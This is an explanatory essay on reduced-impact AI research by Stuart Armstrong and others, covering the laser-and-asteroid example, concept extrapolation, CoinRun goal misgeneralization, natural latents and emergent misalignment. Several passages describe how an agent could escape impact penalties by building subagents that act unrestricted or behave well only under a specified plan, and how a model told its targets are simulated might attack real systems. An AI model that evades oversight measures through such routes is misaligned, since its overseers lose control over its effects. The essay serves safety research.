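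The correction did not remove the underlying difficulty. Bob considers aiming harmless because Alice is off, but his robot must not use that fact, or its good behaviour won't carry over to when she is on. Without that fact, the robot has to allow that Alice's robot might also be aiming, which would make its own aiming high impact, so it might sensibly do nothing. Armstrong accepted that aiming correctly and keeping impact low conflict when Alice is on, and said that his construction was an attempt to carry both motives over anyway. The construction relies on the swing limit being loose enough for a deflected asteroid to count as acceptable impact.

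Another reader returned to subagents, suggesting that Bob's robot could have the goal of building a further robot, a sub-subagent, that does drastic things if and only if Alice is on. Armstrong replied that the design rules out goals containing "if and only if X". The reader then removed X from the wording by defining the variable as "someone has built a sub-subagent with source code S", where S is a fixed string of text. This variable does not mention Alice, and whether anyone has built the sub-subagent does not depend on her, but the code can still contain an instruction to check whether she is on. At one point in the exchange, Armstrong conceded that it "might be the fatal flaw".

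Armstrong answered by considering later evidence. If S is the code of a superintelligent AI that starts a nuclear war if and only if Alice is on, then a war is evidence that someone built that AI, but only if Alice is on. This ties the variable to X, so the test should reject it. The reader pointed out that, by the same argument, the test would also reject "output the correct y-coordinate", because a destroyed asteroid is evidence of a correct y only if Alice is on.

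Armstrong agreed that "the laser destroys the asteroid" could not be a natural category, but thought that "the asteroid hits the Earth" could, since its probability changes by a factor of only about 10. Bob would have a reason to choose the second category, because it allows the robot to aim. This explains how the robot could judge its impact, but not how its goals can mention a correct y-coordinate, which was the reader's example.

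It also relied on the limit on swing to stop the sub-subagent, and the thread showed how weak that protection is. If the chance of nuclear war rises from 1% to 90%, it grows by a factor of 90, while the chance of peace falls by a factor of only about 10, so both changes are within the limit. The asteroid's chance of missing rises by the same amount in the second row of the table. The limit restricts the size of a change in probability, whether the change is good or bad, so a limit loose enough to let the laser work would also allow this rise in the chance of war.

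### Exempting the deflection

Armstrong proposed to repair this by reducing the limit from 100 to 2 and exempting the deflection from it. In a week's time, someone either will or won't announce that the asteroid missed. Call the announcement A. The designers then compare only worlds in which A happens:

1/2 ≤ P(values | X and A) / P(values | not-X and A) ≤ 2

The asteroid misses in both cases being compared, by luck when Alice is off and usually because of the laser when she is on. The deflection therefore no longer counts as a change, while a 1% chance of war can rise to at most 2%. The exemption should also allow the asteroid's deflection in the last row of the table, although the comparison is then with the very rare worlds where it misses by luck.

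Armstrong and Levinstein use the same device for an AI that gives stock-market advice. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. The announcement is that the recommended stock outperformed all the others. Without the AI, this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, which is unusual but not bizarre. The AI must keep the world close to one in which people picked the best stock by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein call it a "probability pump", which makes a good outcome more likely when it could have happened anyway.

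They condition on an announcement because it is easier to define than success. Giving an AI the goal of causing the announcement would be very dangerous, since the AI could do that without achieving anything. But they use the announcement only to select which worlds to compare, and in a world without the AI, it is a reasonable sign that things went well.

The repair looks sound, but it gives up much of what made the laser design interesting. It exempts a named result from the penalty, and Armstrong had wanted to avoid special exemptions for the AI's effects, though the AI's message is still subject to the penalty. The stock-market design also needs only one AI, so once the laser design relies on the announcement, it is hard to see what the second AI adds.

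Participants in the thread also discussed a series of AIs that would each slightly change the chance of some event, but nobody knew how to stop them from making bad events more likely too. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of known problems with reduced impact includes a similar danger, that several AIs could together have a large effect even though none does individually. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch. The laser example is designed to use the same loophole.

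### How Armstrong left it

Armstrong listed three ways the July design could fail. The bad one is that the rules against mixed variables fail. In the other two, which he called graceful, Bob might be unable to write safe goals for a robot under all the restrictions and so do nothing, or it might get round the attempt to increase its impact and remain an ordinary reduced-impact AI that achieves little. Armstrong wrote that he was "not sure the idea is sound, at least not yet", and later added a note that the post was unclear and needed redoing.

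In their paper, which Armstrong announced in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein present the laser as a method for AIs that don't know about each other, then ask whether subagents could extend it. They don't offer the July design as a solution. One remaining obstacle is that a subagent might learn that low impact includes not aiming the laser, which is Slider's difficulty again. They suggest natural categories or the announcement as possible remedies. The other obstacle is the rule that allows a nuclear war when the other AI is on, for which they only refer readers to the 2015 posts.

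Armstrong also tried to deal with subagents directly, but in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) he doubted that anyone could define one. A corporation might qualify, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer. His best attempt at a definition was to look for things that react and plan, for instance by diverting a meteor that would otherwise have had a large effect. But an AI could then design its subagents not to react in the specified way. Reduced impact avoids the need for a definition by limiting what subagents can bring about, though he warned that any hole in the measure of impact would leave them unrestricted.

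A few months later, in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he tried measuring how much information a robot processes. Suppose a paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, opening one door seals the rest, and someone will announce the right door after the AI goes to sleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement always succeeds, so the success rate shows which kind of robot the AI built. Guards at the doors complicate the measurement, because a robot with a neutron bomb needs much less information to get past them than one that has to talk its way through. Armstrong thought the approach would probably fail "without something more".

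Armstrong returned to the problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), which examines attainable utility preservation, a newer penalty for changes in an agent's own ability to achieve other goals. In one example, an agent's goal on a grid is to have someone press a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could reach a red one. The short route to the blue button passes near the red button, so the agent would be penalized for taking it. Instead, it builds a robot to go and stays where it is. It avoids the penalty because it is no closer to the red button and does not control the robot.

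In another version, the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent programs its robot to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction. From then on the agent does nothing, so its penalty is always zero, however much the robot does. If the penalty looks further ahead and assumes that the agent will follow a particular plan, the agent can program the robot to cooperate only when the agent follows that plan and to act without restriction otherwise. The agent then never follows the plan. Bob's robot in the April design exploits the penalty in the same way, since it is safe only while Alice is off, and the designers have switched her on.

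## From natural categories to concept extrapolation in trained systems

A penalty based on attainable utility limits an agent that acts for itself, but fails once the agent can send a robot instead. In *Value extrapolation, concept extrapolation, model splintering*, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, his colleague at the Oxford company Aligned AI, treat this kind of failure as one general problem. They argue that an agent's attainable utility is a good guide to its power and side effects in typical situations, but not in more general ones, where limiting attainable utility no longer limits power or side effects. If designers could extend the concepts of power and side effects to these new situations, they could build low-impact AIs.

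### Model splintering

Armstrong and Gorman define model splintering as what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in another. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the first model to the second. When the concept is a goal, a value or a reward, they call the breakdown "value splintering" and the extension "value extrapolation".

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Once medicine had separated these features, people had to decide which mattered, and most now use brain death. Franklin and colleagues think that all concepts outside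 mathematics are collections of correlated features, so any of them could splinter.

Armstrong gave a physics example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. One model uses the ideal gas law to relate a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. A later model describes the gas as atoms bouncing around. To compare the two, a physicist translates each description into the other's terms and checks whether they give the same probabilities. If the atoms behave simply enough, the ideal gas law still holds as a statistical summary of the new model. Otherwise, the comparison shows errors in the law, and the physicist needs a better one, such as the van der Waals equation.

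Some concepts have more than one successor. Everyday remarks about hot and cold days led to both the physicist's definition of temperature and the neuroscience of how heat feels.

Armstrong also developed a general formalism for such changes. In the slides for *"Generalised" models*, a model consists of sets of features and possible environments, along with a probability distribution, and Armstrong studies how one model maps onto another. He told Filan he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. It is so general that he could easily construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He thought that experiments would do more than theory to show how hard it is to extrapolate human values.

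### What changed after 2015

Armstrong's slides list low impact among the safety problems that involve splintering. But neither the slides nor the interview mentions the president or the asteroid, so any comparison between those examples and concept extrapolation is an interpretation, not his own.

The 2015 test requires designers to know which X they are worried about and to check variables for it in advance, whereas the later method does not need anyone to name X. An AI learns from labelled examples, is then given new, unlabelled data, and detects that features which used to occur together no longer do. It generates several goals that fit the original examples, and a person or a further procedure chooses between them.

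In the president example, the AI would observe a world in which the president had survived, without being told how to behave there. It would need to recognise that "prevent nuclear war" and "prevent nuclear war if the president died, prevent peace otherwise" both fit its earlier training. This would help if nobody had thought of the president's death as a risk. However, the AI has to observe the new situation before it acts, and a dangerous AI might act first.

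### Faces and double digits

Aligned AI first tested the method on pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written across it, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A classifier can get all the labels right using either the expression or the word. The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "sad" and unsmiling faces marked "happy". An algorithm must use both sets to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. A person can then show which classifier they wanted by labelling a single mismatched picture.

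The task is harder when few of the unlabelled pictures are mixed. In 2022, Aligned AI reported that its method was 92.5% accurate when a tenth of them were mixed, compared with about 75% for mostly random behaviour. An earlier method, DivDis, worked best when about half the pictures were mixed.

One reader thought this looked more like a clustering problem than a test of behaviour in new situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and then work out how to label the other two. There are four ways to do this:

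| Rule learned | Smiling face marked "sad" | Unsmiling face marked "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | happy | sad |
| Word | sad | happy |
| Either one is enough | happy | happy |
| Both must agree | sad | sad |

All four rules fit the labelled pictures, but the benchmark requires only the first two. Armstrong told Filan that the choice of two was a human judgement about which features matter. The data show that the expression and the word do not always match, but not that these are the only two rules worth considering.

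Armstrong's double-digit example shows how unlabelled data can help an algorithm choose which features to distinguish. Each labelled image has either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an algorithm could use hundreds, since the upper-left curve of one zero is enough to identify the label. If many of the unlabelled images have a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the algorithm should separate the left and right halves.

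This resembles Armstrong's 2015 argument that whether a category is natural depends on the available evidence. It also has the same weakness, because an algorithm given unrepresentative data may separate the wrong features.

### The CoinRun experiments

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, just as Armstrong's two coup rules produce the same behaviour if the president dies.

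Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this in *CoinRun* without giving the agent any rewards on the new levels. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their alternative agent used a proprietary algorithm called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After ordinary training, this agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded images from its first 50 time steps on each. ACE compared these images with the earlier rewarded and unrewarded ones and proposed two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

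A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the coin. That agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of the reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
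|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The baseline is how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it. The standard agent does only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps because it has learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. The ACE agent does 16.20 points better. In one level, the standard agent passes the coin and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin.

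The ACE agent seems to have learned to pursue the coin, but Armstrong and colleagues' word "solve" is too strong. The agent still misses the coin on more than a quarter of levels. The best score also depends on a person choosing the right goal, which is information about the reward, even if only one bit. Only the prudent agent avoids this. No comparison agent practised on the new levels with the wrong goal, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Because ACE is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily find out why it works.

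If designers know what will change, a simpler remedy is to vary it in training. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often if its position had sometimes varied in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed coins randomly within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. This works well for a game, but designers cannot vary a president's death in the same way, and they cannot vary a condition they have not thought of.

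Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, reported that ACE had passed a test based on an old machine-learning story, in which a classifier meant to detect tanks learns to detect cloudy weather instead. ACE distinguished darkness from the presence of a tank. But Armstrong warned that a well-trained image model could probably pass the same test because it had already seen enough tanks and forests. A high score would then show only that the model's training had covered similar images.

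### Objections to concept extrapolation

Filan raised the problem of grue again in the 2022 interview. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. An AI could extrapolate this goal as "always high", or as "high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then low". Both fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong often suggested handling uncertainty by pursuing a cautious mixture of the candidate goals, but Filan pointed out that these two goals have nothing in common once the blockchain reaches that length.

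Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour suggests them. He also expected strange candidates to cancel out, since a person might suddenly stop valuing human life but might equally start valuing it twice as much. Filan asked how the AI would know that the two were equally likely. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction and said the answer would have to come from prior assumptions. He would base these partly on simplicity, but more on the fact that human values rarely reverse like this and that people say they don't want them to.

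That is a reasonable answer, but it differs from Armstrong's 2015 approach. The naturalness measure was supposed to exclude grue-like goals using only the evidence about X, without defining niceness. In 2022, he excluded them using knowledge of what people value.

An AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, because the goal "make videos of happy people" fits its training data perfectly. Armstrong believed that, for an AI with a good model of the world, "make people happy" would be one of the next-best explanations and much easier to find than an unrelated goal involving stock prices or Jupiter's moons. If so, concept extrapolation would help with symbol grounding, the problem of connecting symbols or data to the things they represent. He called this a "strong belief" and said he had not proved it.

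Armstrong said people often assumed he was relying on human feedback to choose between candidates. He considered such feedback a stopgap for current systems, and thought it was harder to get the right candidate onto the list than to choose from it.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned whether the image experiments would help with much more capable AIs. He expects an AI's abilities to improve suddenly and extend to many new areas without its good behaviour extending too. He thought asking people to label ambiguous data was worth doing, but that it didn't show how to make such an AI pursue a chosen concept in the first place. His colleague Rob Bensinger saw little overlap between making an image classifier cautious and making a highly capable AI safe. Bensinger also worried that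 calling image classifiers "aligned" would create a false sense of progress.

Gorman agreed that the problems were different, but thought researchers needed a smaller version they could study now. Armstrong explained that the faces experiment represented an AI whose model of the world becomes more complicated. The labels stand for its original goal, and the mixed pictures stand for what it learns later. He wanted any change in the AI's model to trigger a change in its goal at the same time. After years of theoretical work, he thought practical experiments were the best way to make progress. Soares was not persuaded. The CoinRun results a year later don't settle the disagreement, because an agent that learns to find a coin has not gone through the kind of change that worries Soares.

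### Natural latents

Soares was more positive about the aims of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who was seeking concepts that very different minds would share. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when this happens. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Two agents can make identical predictions while using different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's, so that translation is possible.

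They call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the variable, the separate parts of the observations tell an observer nothing more about each other.
- **Redundancy:** an observer can work out the variable from any one part.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk of the gas by studying a distant chunk, and a single chunk is enough to find the temperature. The bias of a die meets only the first condition when each part is a single roll, because one roll doesn't reveal the bias.

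Suppose the first agent's variable is natural and the second agent's meets the mediation condition. The second agent's variable must then contain any information that two chunks share. The first agent's variable is shared information because it can be worked out from either chunk, so the second agent's variable must determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents guarantee translation. The second agent could use the entire contents of any one chunk as its latent variable, so translation is guaranteed only if the first agent's variable can be recovered from each chunk alone. This is the redundancy condition. Approximate versions of these results hold when the conditions are nearly met.

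The conditions exclude some grue-like variables. Let G be true if the gas is hot and X holds, or if it is cold and X fails, and suppose that temperature and X are independent. If the chunks contain no trace of X, nobody can work out G from one chunk, so G fails redundancy. If every chunk reveals both X and the temperature, G satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because the chunks still share information that G leaves out.

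However, in the second case the natural latent is temperature and X together, and G and X together contain exactly the same information. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions accept both pairs, so Goodman's symmetry between green and grue remains when evidence of X is everywhere, as it might be after a president's death. Their theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the same observations, whereas Armstrong asked about one AI in two situations.

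### Language models outside their training

Developers of language models face the president question in practice, because they train and test a model under some conditions and then rely on it under others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the problem of a model that does well in training but acts unsafely in a different setting.

There is some evidence that these models learn broader concepts than their training requires. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, introduced by Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans discussed "emergent misalignment", in which a well-behaved model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in unrelated ways. A model that had learned only the narrow rule would not do this. Stronger models are more vulnerable. The finding gives some reason to hope that good behaviour will also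 spread, but it shows that bad behaviour can spread unexpectedly.

Researchers can partly predict such effects. *may research note* (2026) describes experiments that train models on one value and measure how their support for other values changes. Predictions based on how similar the values' patterns of internal activity were had a correlation of about 0.32 with the actual changes. Results from training another model were a better guide, with a correlation of about 0.63, but neither method was close to perfect.

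The president question could also arise in a security test. Suppose testers ask a model to break into computer systems and tell it the systems are simulated, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet.

If X is the condition that the surroundings are simulated, breaking into a system is harmful only when X is false. As long as every target is simulated, a model that attacks only simulated systems behaves the same as one that attacks any system it is given, so the testers could not tell from earlier tests which kind they had. This imagined case also loosely resembles Armstrong's failed attempt to make an AI believe permanently that the president had died, because the testers have given the model a false description of its situation. Unlike Armstrong's AI, the model could still change its mind, but only if it gave enough weight to evidence that the systems were real.

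### Armstrong's 2026 proposal

Armstrong now calls the problem "value generalisation". In August 2026, he proposed a research programme or company to work on it in three stages. An AI would first learn to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for its values. It would then learn to identify the relevant features, and finally to make a good decision and improve it with outside feedback.

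Armstrong argues that extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts, because scientists can abandon a concept that stops being useful. They kept a revised concept of heat and dropped vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering cannot drop the concept of suffering when its model of the world changes.

Armstrong expects any solution to make AIs more capable too, so he wants researchers to find one while the systems are still relatively weak. He also wants an independent ethics board to own the resulting intellectual property and be able to block its use. He accepts that the programme depends on a judgement that these failures are similar enough to treat as a single problem, and he thinks the best way to find out whether they are is to try.
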